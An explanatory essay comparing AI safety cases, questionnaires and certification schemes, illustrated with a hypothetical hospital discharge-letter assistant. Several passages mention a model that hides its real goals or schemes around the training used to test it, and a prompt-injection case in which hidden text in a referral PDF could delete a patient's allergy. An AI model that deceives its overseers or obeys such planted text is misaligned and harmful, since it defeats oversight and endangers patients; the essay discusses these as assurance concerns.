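CAE has a small set of standard steps. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, the company measures how often doctors miss planted mistakes, as a stand-in for real ones. A side-claim states what has to be true for a step to work, which in this example is that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the assistant's own. Writing the side-claim down doesn't make it true, but it lets a reviewer ask for evidence of it.

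### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types, each of which could arise in the wrong-dose argument:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Another hospital might report two wrong doses in its first 900 drafts.
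- An undermining defeater is a doubt about the quality of the evidence. The pharmacists might have overlooked some wrong doses after checking hundreds of correct ones.
- An undercutting defeater is a doubt about whether the evidence supports the claim. The planted mistakes might have been obvious, such as ten times the normal dose, while the assistant's mistakes are plausible, such as the dose from admission.

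The company could investigate the doubt about planted mistakes by repeating the trial with real errors from an earlier version of the assistant. If doctors missed 60 of 300, or 20%, the company could no longer claim that they miss fewer than 1 in 10. Even if 1 in 1,000 drafts contained a wrong dose, about 1 in 5,000 signed letters would too, which is twice the limit. The company would have to improve the product, perhaps by highlighting every dose that changed during the patient's stay, or make a weaker claim.

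The doubt about the pharmacists is easier to settle. A second team could recheck a sample of the drafts. If it found no wrong doses that the pharmacists had missed, the company could add a fifth sub-claim, that the pharmacists would have recognised a wrong dose, and cite the second check as evidence.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the main claim requires all five to be true. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even if they are not independent, the chance that at least one sub-claim is false is no greater than the sum of the five doubts, 5 × 5% = 25%, so confidence is at least 75%. It could be as high as 95% if the sub-claims are all true or all false together.

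These figures apply to the main claim only if the inference is valid, meaning that the main claim must be true whenever all five sub-claims are. If the main claim could be false even when all five sub-claims are true, the reviewer also has to account for that possibility.

With the original four sub-claims, the figure would have been 81% if the doubts were independent. Adding the second check of the drafts improved the argument but lowered the figure to 77%, because the writers now counted a doubt about the pharmacists that had been there all along. A low figure may therefore mean that the writers were thorough.

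### Assurance 2.0 and a cyber-misuse case

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for deciding how much confidence a safety case deserves. The developer first builds the case, then looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and tries to resolve them, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Reviewers can assign probabilities to the claims, but only after they have judged the argument sound.

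Reviewers also consider how much the evidence changed their confidence in a claim. One measure is log(P(C|E) / P(C)), where P(C) is a reviewer's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence and P(C|E) is the confidence afterwards. If a reviewer was already 94% sure that doctors catch most wrong doses and the trial raised this to 95%, the result is close to zero, because the trial added little even though the final confidence is high.

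Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an AI model can't give attackers much help with cyberattacks. They worked through one small part in detail, using invented figures. The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. It rested on three sub-claims: one day to detect the attack, five days to revise the safety case and one day to shut the model down. A side-claim was that there would be no delay between these steps.

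Confidence in the evidence for the three sub-claims was 60%, 90% and 80%, and there was some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the confidence levels gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. To reach 95% confidence in this claim, which was only a small part of the whole safety case, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. Barrett and colleagues say both calculations assume independence, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it.

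It is also hard to know where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an old and small language model, to estimate them while playing experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own for up to five rounds. For seven of the template's eight defeaters, they put the probability that the defeater would hold between 62% and 73%. They gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the training used to test it. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

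Many specialists distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a technique usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

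Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the figures mainly for comparison, which seems sensible. The company could use them to decide whether to spend its next month on another doctors' trial or on more test records, but a hospital shouldn't treat 77% as the probability that the assistant is safe.

### Ready-made arguments

Few AI developers have written a safety case before, so a template can save them from starting with a blank page. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types. For instance, a company can claim that its system is safe outright, that it is as safe as what it replaces, that it is safe within certain limits, or that it lacks the ability to do harm. The team, from CSIRO, the Australian agency behind the question bank, then combined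 these types into four reusable patterns:

- The discovery pattern is for systems whose hazards come to light only during testing. The developer explains each new hazard, fixes it and tests again.
- The marginal-risk pattern is for tasks with no agreed right answer. The developer argues that the system is no worse than the current way of working.
- The evolution pattern is for systems that keep changing. The developer argues that each update leaves the system at least as safe as before.
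- The threshold pattern is for systems that must meet several numerical limits. The developer explains how the limits fit together and which take priority.

The evolution pattern connects safety claims to monitoring after launch, which no more than 10% of the studies in the review did. If the supplier of the discharge-letter assistant updated its model, the company would follow the pattern by repeating the 3,000 tests and the doctors' trial before relying on the old claim.

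Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried the marginal-risk pattern on a government system for scoring companies' bids for contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human with the AI. The team used a limit of 5% and concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

That is weak evidence for the claim, which also covered safety and fairness. A gap of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is too small to show an improvement, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong score. The limit is also generous. If it applies to the difference between the two rates, as the pattern requires, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the system would still pass. Developers can use a template to check that they have stated a limit, but this doesn't ensure that the limit is sensible.

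### York's BIG argument

A safety case for a language model can be sound and still leave out the hospital. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a way to connect arguments about the model with arguments about its use. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the University of York team divides the whole into four linked arguments. The examples from the discharge-letter assistant are invented:

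| Argument | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Trade-offs between safety and other values | Reading a patient's full history might prevent errors but reduce privacy |
| System safety | The model together with people, equipment and procedures | Doctors check every draft |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job | A small model flags unusual doses |
| General-purpose model | A model that can do many jobs | The language model sometimes invents facts |

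The links between the arguments matter most. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training, so the clinical claim about the hazard and the technical claim about the training support each other. If doctors later changed their view of the hazard, the engineers would know which part of the training to revisit.

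BIG gives the developer a place to justify each trade-off to the people affected, but it can't determine how much privacy a hospital should give up for fewer errors.

### Paper safety

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave also warned that a diagram with "acceptably safe" at the top can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its writers try to support a conclusion they already accept.

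MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the wider problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. An AI company could do the same if its safety team spent the month before launch polishing a diagram instead of testing referrals.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. One of her main objections, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that they can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe may not look very hard for signs that it isn't, and a regulator who reads the argument may come to share this bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015)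 cites research indicating that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't also suffer badly from confirmation bias. His question is fair, since any approval process can suffer from wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that safety cases are free of the problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They say another common objection rests on a false premise, that developers write safety cases only at the end of development.

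One remedy is to have other people look for flaws in the argument. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, with a defence and a prosecution. They recommend challengers from the developer's own team, elsewhere in the company and outside it. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch a missile by accident.

The comparison with a trial works only if the reviewers challenging the safety case have enough time and access. If the company selects the 3,000 test records and shows the reviewers only a summary, they can't discover that the company left out the most complicated patients.

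### The York critique of AI safety cases

Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with Feakins and another colleague. The paper finds much the same fault in recent safety cases for the most advanced AI models that he had called a false premise about safety cases in general. Feakins and colleagues write that developers of these models mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to explain the design decisions that make an accident unlikely, not just report that the plane didn't crash during tests.

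Feakins and colleagues want the argument to run from the start of development until the developer retires the system. Their example, written in GSN, covers two dangers: a model that hides its real goals from its developers, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, it includes measures during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, not from one real model, so the example shows what such an argument could look like but doesn't show that any model is safe.

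They also criticize how AI researchers use the notation. The cyber-misuse template links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already supplied some of the missing steps, including the claim about the seven-day limit, when they expanded this part of the template.

The comparison with aircraft is less helpful for evidence. Aircraft engineers understand how a design decision affects the way a plane flies, but as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nobody understands a language model that well. Knowing how a developer trained a model therefore gives only a rough idea of what it will do, so the safety case will have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

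Early decisions still matter. If the company designed the discharge-letter assistant to show the source of every dose next to the draft, it could explain why doctors are likely to notice mistakes, as well as report how many they caught in a trial.

### Can language models review a safety case?

Even a careful reviewer can miss a fallacy in a 500-page document. In the wrong-dose argument, for example, "wrong dose" might mean any incorrect figure in the main claim but only a dangerous one in the pharmacists' instructions, which would make the test results look better than they are. Yu and colleagues, citing the safety-case researcher Tim Kelly, explain that reviewers who first have to find the argument in a long document may check its presentation more than its logic.

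Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review safety and security arguments. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the text of four arguments written by people, three of which were safety cases and one of which was about security. Each model reviewed each argument on each of four criteria, such as whether the structure was correct and whether the reasoning was convincing. They used three styles of instruction and ran each five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

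The models rated the arguments from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed), and their averages fell between 2.5 and 3.75. But they hardly agreed on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa may exaggerate the differences because it treats ratings of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, but a developer still couldn't rely on one model's score.

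The written comments were more useful. In the safety case for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, DeepSeek-R1 found no support for the claim that the makers had dealt with overdoses. Gemini found the same gap, but it also wrongly reported that a claim about underdoses had no support, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models missed some unfinished claims and sometimes made things up. Detailed instructions made their reviews much better.

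Newer models may well do better than these four, which are now old. Measuring their performance is a more lasting problem. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each argument, so one of them graded the reviews by hand for how informative, coherent and useful they were. A review could score well on all three and still miss the most important fault. Researchers could find out how often that happens by planting known fallacies in safety cases and counting how many the models and human reviewers find.

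## What does a questionnaire miss that a safety case shows, and the reverse?

Published question lists on safety and security cover mostly the same topics. A detailed example is the 160-page AI Assessment Catalog from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, published in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023). It is meant for both developers and outside assessors. The table gives a shortened version of one of its requirements for each of the usual topics.

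| Topic | Requirement in the Fraunhofer catalogue |
|---|---|
| Data | Show that the test data includes enough possible accidents and critical situations |
| Testing | Before launch, trigger every relevant malfunction and check the response |
| Robustness | Check how the model copes with noisy or manipulated inputs |
| Access control | Record who may see or change the data, how often and why |
| Attacks on the model | Analyse how someone could tamper with the training data or the model |
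| Human oversight | Explain how people can step in to prevent an accident |
| Incidents | Log accidents and analyse their causes |
| Change control | After retraining, test on both old and new data |

One of the catalogue's 19 risk areas, functional safety, deals with injury and damage when the AI malfunctions. It lists 14 measures, of which ten concern the software around the model and only one concerns the system in operation. A developer must document all 14 but run tests for only seven. For some security measures, such as backups and protecting the model from tampering, documents alone are enough.

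Other lists are narrower. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American research organisation MITRE, covers only security and leaves out reliability, fairness and explainability. It sorts threats by whether they affect the system's surroundings, software, model or data, and provides more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers for assessors. An assessor using it on the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant would look into tampering, but the framework doesn't cover how often the assistant copies a wrong dose by accident, because that is a question of reliability.

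### What a fixed list leaves out

Poretschkin and colleagues designed the Fraunhofer catalogue to supplement existing standards, so they left out risks that aren't specific to AI, such as poor code, insecure hardware and most faults in the ordinary software around the model. They also left out accidents that happen while the AI is working correctly. For example, if a driverless car recognises a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop, the functional safety section doesn't cover the collision.

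The discharge-letter assistant has the same kind of problem. A doctor might type the wrong dose into the prescribing system, and the assistant might copy it into the letter. The AI has made no mistake, but the patient still gets the wrong dose. A catalogue about AI can reasonably exclude this hazard, as long as the hospital knows it has to check for it some other way.

The catalogue also misses interactions between AI components, because it is written for products that contain only one. An assessor can use it on several components, but only separately. Suppose the assistant used one model to summarise the patient's records and another to write the letter. The first might produce good summaries by any normal test but leave out the date the patient should stop taking a blood thinner. The second might write accurate letters from the summaries it receives. Both models could pass separate assessments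 even though the letter has no stop date.

A list for all kinds of AI also can't include every hazard of a particular product. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge this and tell developers to look for other risks themselves. When Lee and colleagues reviewed 16 frameworks for their question bank, they found little guidance on adapting questions to different settings. Some requirements fit badly as a result. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires a stop function in products that could injure people, based on a standard for industrial robots. Stopping a robot arm can prevent an injury, but a wrong letter causes harm after the GP has received it. The hospital would benefit more from a way to find and correct letters it has already sent.

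A questionnaire can also miss threats that emerged after it was written. The German original of the catalogue came out in July 2021, before ChatGPT. Its security section covers adversarial examples (inputs altered to force a particular output) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). An assessor could count hidden text in a referral as an adversarial example, but the section's defences, such as encryption and limits on the number of requests, would do little against one malicious PDF. Fraunhofer has since adapted the method for models that generate text.

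### How much risk is acceptable?

Few lists limit how much risk may remain after all safeguards are in place. Poretschkin and colleagues discuss one attempt at a fixed limit, a German plan for AI standards that uses the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The plan recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A translated letter with one wrong digit in a dose could score far above 45, so the score is very weak evidence of whether the letter is safe.

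Poretschkin and colleagues set no general limits, because a number that suits one product would be too strict or too lax for another. The developer has to choose targets and justify them. Kressel and colleagues similarly let each organisation decide how to handle the remaining risk, such as by accepting it or insuring against it.

A safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either, but its writer has to put a figure or some other limit in the claim. In the discharge-letter example, the limit is 1 wrong dose in 10,000 signed letters. A hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year could therefore expect up to five wrong doses a year, and its doctors can discuss whether that is too many, which they couldn't do with a questionnaire rating of 3 for dose testing.

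### Why should good answers mean a safe system?

Questionnaire writers presumably have reasons to think that good answers make a system safer, but they rarely include those reasons. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the same problem in safety standards for machinery. An engineer works out how dangerous a failure would be, uses that to determine a safety integrity level, and looks up the measures required for that level in a table. An auditor can check that the company took every measure, but the reasons those measures make the machine safe enough remain implicit.

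This works for simple devices, such as a light barrier that stops a machine when somebody reaches into it. It works less well for a mobile robot that has to predict where people will walk, because the standards were written on the assumption that safety functions would be simple. Adding AI measures to the table wouldn't solve the problem. The standards don't specify how effective the existing software measures have to be, so there is nothing to compare the new ones with. At the highest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that machine-learning models for common classification tasks were wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, even after many precautions.

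In a safety case, the writer has to state the reasoning, so other people can challenge it. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if the heat is detectable through their clothes. If the safety case states this assumption, a manager whose staff wear insulated suits in a cold store can object. On a questionnaire, the company might just answer "yes" when asked whether the machine detects people.

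A questionnaire is complete when somebody has answered every question, but according to Barrett and colleagues, a safety case is incomplete until its writers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Reviewers can still miss a defeater, and a written argument can still be bad, as critics of safety cases point out, but a bad argument is easier to find when it is written down.

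### The discharge-letter grid beside its safety case

The company behind the discharge-letter assistant has a grid of 20 answers, 19 scoring 3 and one scoring 1. It also has a safety case for the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 signed letters contain a wrong dose introduced by the assistant, on six wards where a doctor checks every draft. The table shows which document would reveal each of six gaps to the hospital.

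| Gap | Question grid | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| A referral could contain hidden instructions | **Exposed.** The answer scores 1 | **Missed.** The claim is only about wrong doses, and the tests used ordinary records |
| Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones | **Missed.** The trial scores 3 | **Exposed.** The inference step depends on it |
| The assistant and the doctor may fail on the same records | **Missed.** The two answers score 3 separately | **Exposed.** The argument multiplies their failure rates |
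| The test records may not resemble the patients on the wards | **Missed.** Testing on past records scores 3 | **Exposed.** One sub-claim is about this |
| The prescribing system may hold the wrong dose | **Missed.** No question covers it | **Partly exposed.** It appears as an assumption, without evidence |
| The letter may leave out a medicine | **Missed.** No question covers it | **Missed.** The claim is only about wrong doses |

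The safety case misses the hidden instructions even though its reasoning about doses may be sound. If the attack removes a patient's penicillin allergy from the letter, the claim about doses could still be true. A defender of safety cases could fairly reply that the company should have started with a full list of hazards, including missing allergies, but someone at the company would have to think of that hazard. The author of a standard question may have learned about prompt injection from another product, and every company that receives the question then has to address it.

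The safety case is much better at showing whether two safeguards fail together. Suppose a tenth of patients' records are complicated, and doctors miss 30% of the wrong doses in letters for those patients but only 8% in the rest. In a trial with planted mistakes spread evenly over all the records, doctors would miss about 10%. But if the assistant made all its mistakes on the complicated records, doctors would miss 30% of them. At 1 wrong dose per 1,000 drafts, 3 in 10,000 signed letters would then be wrong, three times the limit. The grid has good answers about the assistant and about the doctors, but no question about whether they have trouble with the same patients.

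### The case for questionnaires

A developer decides what to claim in its safety case, so it can choose a claim that is easy to support. With a questionnaire, the buyer chooses the questions. The company that never tested hidden instructions could write an excellent safety case about doses, but it can't answer the buyer's question about hidden instructions well without doing the test. Readers can also easily spot a blank or evasive answer, whereas they have to know a lot about a product to notice that its safety case leaves out a hazard.

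Leaving the reasoning implicit is also less of a problem for established security measures. Security specialists worked out long ago why a hospital should have secure staff logins and install software patches, and their reasons apply to the discharge-letter assistant as much as to any other software. Making every supplier write them out again would take time away from testing. An explicit argument is most useful where the old reasons may not apply, such as whether a doctor will notice a language model's mistakes.

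Questionnaires can also take little work. When Lee and colleagues tested their question bank on eight AI projects, they chose three to five questions for each of eight ethical principles and scheduled a 90-minute interview per project. A hospital could assess several suppliers that way in a week. To write the safety case for the discharge-letter assistant, a company needs people who understand medicine, statistics and the software, and they have to agree on how their evidence fits together. With a questionnaire, a security manager can answer the security questions without understanding the dose trial.

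The saving is smaller for a detailed questionnaire. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job-matching software, describes the Fraunhofer catalogue as effective for organising an assessment but heavy on documentation. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used it on software that recognises emotions in faces, but covered only two of its six dimensions, leaving out other relevant ones for lack of time.

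Small companies feel these costs most. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presents the voluntary MISSION KI standard for low-risk AI, which is partly for start-ups and other small firms with limited means. For a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes, a short set of questions is probably enough, and a full safety case could cost more than any harm it would prevent.

### Comparing products and keeping up with change

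A buyer choosing between five discharge-letter assistants can compare the suppliers' answers to the same question. Safety cases are harder to compare, because one supplier might claim fewer than 1 wrong dose in 10,000 letters, while another claims that its letters are no worse than those doctors write unaided. In their work on safety-case patterns, Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases to help oversight bodies compare systems. A registry would make the documents easier to find, but suppliers would also have to agree on what to measure before their safety cases could be compared directly.

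Identical ratings can also mislead. Two suppliers might both get a 3 for dose testing, even though one used records from elderly patients taking fifteen medicines and the other used records from healthy 30-year-olds. The buyer has to ask for the test results to compare the suppliers properly.

When a new kind of attack appears, the owner of a questionnaire can add one question and send it to every supplier. With safety cases, each company must work out which of its own claims the attack affects. The safety case is more useful when a single product changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on another company's model, which may change outside the product owner's control. If that happened to the discharge-letter assistant, the sub-claim about the tested version would be false, and the main claim would lose its support. The ratings in the grid would stay the same until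 someone reassessed them.

Safety and security measures can also affect each other. To stop hidden instructions, the company might remove all invisible text from a PDF before the model reads it. But when a hospital scans a paper referral, the scanning software often stores the recognised words in an invisible layer behind the image. The filter could delete all of the referral's text, including the allergy. In a questionnaire with separate sections for safety and security, the filter might get a good rating and this problem might never come up. A safety case could connect the two, with one claim that attackers can't remove an allergy and another that the filter doesn't. It would do so only if its writers treated attacks as a cause of harm from the start, which didn't happen in the wrong-dose argument.

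### UL 4600: questions that test a safety case

Some methods combine the pooled experience in a list with the explicit reasoning in an argument. One is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020. It standardizes the safety case. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering Technology for *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

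Most of the nearly 300 pages of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, consist of requirements, each followed by a list of prompts. Koopman calls these "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads that have to be detected on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt is labelled mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The company has to consider each prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to build a car that can handle everything on the list.

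A company can also exclude a situation from the conditions in which its vehicles operate, but it must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In an example from UL (2023), a company decides that its vehicles won't drive in snow. It still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast, so it argues that the vehicles can stop safely enough in their lane, and presents evidence that this will rarely be necessary where they operate.

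The maker of the discharge-letter assistant could use prompts in the same way. One prompt might cover a medicine taken weekly, such as methotrexate, which could kill a patient who took the weekly dose every day. Another might cover a medicine that the patient takes at home but that isn't in the hospital's records. If the company excluded children, it would have to explain what happens when a 15-year-old is on an adult ward. With prompts like these, the company's writers would probably have noticed that their claim didn't cover missing medicines.

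According to Koopman, people see how thick ANSI/UL 4600 is and assume they have to do everything in it, when they only have to do what matters. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* also says that a company needn't address topics that don't apply to its vehicle. Someone still has to decide which topics apply, and a company might dismiss an awkward prompt too quickly. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The assessor may be an employee of the company, though Koopman recommends an outside body.

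UL also sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Apart from a few prompts specific to driverless vehicles, its only security requirement is a general security plan. It doesn't cover how well people supervise a vehicle. If a car gives a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, an assessor checks that the driver gets the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough.

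That last exclusion makes sense for driverless cars, but the safety case for the discharge-letter assistant relies on a doctor checking every draft. A medical version would need prompts about tired doctors and busy wards. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) matches 20 principles of assurance with critical questions. It reports that practitioners at a workshop found gaps in this same area, how people and AI work together, and in data governance and explainability.

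UL's lists are not meant to be exhaustive, and they go out of date. UL originally expected to update the standard about once a year, but its most recent listed edition is from March 2023. One remedy is to collect evidence while the vehicles are in use. Companies do this by tracking safety performance indicators, which show whether the assumptions in the safety case hold on the road (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). The discharge-letter company could track how many doses doctors correct each week and look for a jump after a model update. A sudden fall would also be worth checking, because it might mean that doctors had stopped reading carefully.

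### From Fraunhofer's criteria to an overall judgement

An assessor who completes the Fraunhofer catalogue ends up with an argument, although the catalogue looks like a long questionnaire. The assessor first decides how much damage a failure could cause in each of six dimensions, such as reliability or data protection. The assessor can usually skip a dimension if the potential damage is low. For the others, the developer analyses the risks, sets criteria, and documents the measures and tests. The developer then has to explain why these are enough to meet the criteria.

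An unmet criterion doesn't lead to automatic failure. The assessor collects the remaining risks in each dimension and judges them to be negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The overall judgement follows from these:

- If any remaining risk is unacceptable, the product is not trustworthy.
- If a remaining risk is non-negligible, the product can be trustworthy only if reducing that risk would conflict with another dimension, and the developer justifies the choice.
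- If every remaining risk is negligible, the product is trustworthy.

Suppose the discharge-letter company keeps the details of its filter for hidden text secret, so that attackers can't work around it. Doctors then know less about why the software removed something from a referral. The company could defend the secrecy by pointing to a conflict between security and transparency. It couldn't defend its failure to test for hidden instructions that way, because testing wouldn't make any other risk worse. The assistant would fail despite 19 good answers out of 20, unless the assessor considered the risk negligible.

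When certain technical safeguards back each other up, developers must also show that the safeguards are unlikely to fail together. If the hospital applied this rule to the assistant and the doctor, it would find out about the complicated records.

The method depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. "Negligible" has no fixed meaning, so two assessors could disagree about the same product. But they would have to give their reasons in writing, so the hospital could see whether they disagreed about the chance of an attack or about how much harm a missing allergy record would cause.

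### Turning questions into claims

A simpler way to combine the methods is to rewrite the questions as claims. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), for officials who approve driverless vehicles, has questions that begin "Has the applicant shown that". Removing those words from one question leaves the claim that safety-critical electronic components are within their expected lifetime.

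The discharge-letter company could do this with its grid in four steps, for example with the question about planted mistakes:

1. Write the answer as a claim with a limit: doctors miss fewer than 1 in 10 of the wrong doses in drafts.
2. Attach the evidence: in a trial, they missed 15 of 300.
3. State why the evidence is enough: the planted mistakes were as hard to spot as real ones.
4. Look for a reason to doubt it: most of the planted doses might have been ten times too high.

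The MISSION KI standard uses a similar breakdown. According to an OECD catalogue, it divides six broad values into criteria, then into indicators, and finally into things an assessor can observe. For the assistant, reliability might have correct medication lists as a criterion, testing for dose errors as an indicator, and the number of wrong doses per 1,000 drafts as the thing observed.

If the company rewrote all 20 questions as claims, it still wouldn't have a safety case. It would also need to explain why the claims together make the assistant safe enough, which means arguing that they cover every important hazard. While making that argument, it might notice that none of the claims is about missing medicines.

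Questions can also help people review an argument that already exists. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) mentions a framework by Yuan and Kelly in which reviewers use set questions to judge whether each type of reasoning is plausible. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for each doubt about a safety case. Its headings are what, who, when, where, why and how. A card for the doubt about planted mistakes might look like this:

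| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the assistant's own |
| Who | A pharmacist who reviewed the trial |
| When | Before launch, on the tested version of the software |
| Where | The doctors' check, on all six wards |
| Why | If doctors miss 1 in 5 real mistakes, the error limit no longer holds |
| How | Repeat the trial with real mistakes, and reopen the card after every model update |

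The card would help a reviewer who joins two years later understand why the company ran a second trial. Gohar and colleagues based the card on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and tried it on two systems. They left user studies to future work, so there's no evidence yet on whether reviewers find more faults with the cards than without them.

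## What does certification against a standard add?

Certification adds an outside auditor who checks a company against published requirements, records where it falls short and returns later to check again. A questionnaire or safety case can also have an outside reviewer, but certification always does.

### From requirement to surveillance audit

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that CSIRO used to check its question bank for gaps, requires a company to reassess the risks of its AI systems at planned intervals and whenever it makes a significant change. Suppose the company behind the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant applies for a certificate. An auditor gathers audit evidence by reading the company's risk assessments, interviewing the people who wrote them and comparing the assessment dates with the list of software releases. If the company switched to a new language model in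 March but didn't reassess the risks until June, the auditor reports a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement.

One late assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the certifier could accept a plan for fixing it. If the company had never reassessed anything, the nonconformity would be major, and the company would have to fix the problem and prove it had done so before getting the certificate. These certificates usually last three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the standard.

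Certifiers must also follow standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers any body that certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for those that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, such as what their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body checks the certifiers. In Britain this is UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

### A certified company can sell an unsafe product

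ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to run its work. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it has criteria and applies them. If the company decided that 1 wrong dose in 500 letters was acceptable, wrote down its reasons and monitored the rate, it could meet the requirement with a product that no hospital should use. Auditors also check only a sample of the company's work, so if it sells ten other products, they might never open the file on the discharge-letter assistant.

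A product certifier, by contrast, examines or tests the product. For a kettle, the certifier might measure how hot the handle gets and compare the result with a limit in the standard. A similar certificate for the assistant would require a limit on wrong doses, a method of testing for them and a rule about which software updates invalidate the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 has none of these. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might think the certifier had approved the product.

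The certificate is still useful, although a hospital would also need the results of the dose tests. A company with a working procedure for changes is more likely to repeat those tests after a model update, and a yearly audit makes it harder to abandon the procedure after the sale. Some schemes, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, combine a management-system certificate with questionnaire answers.

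### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU?

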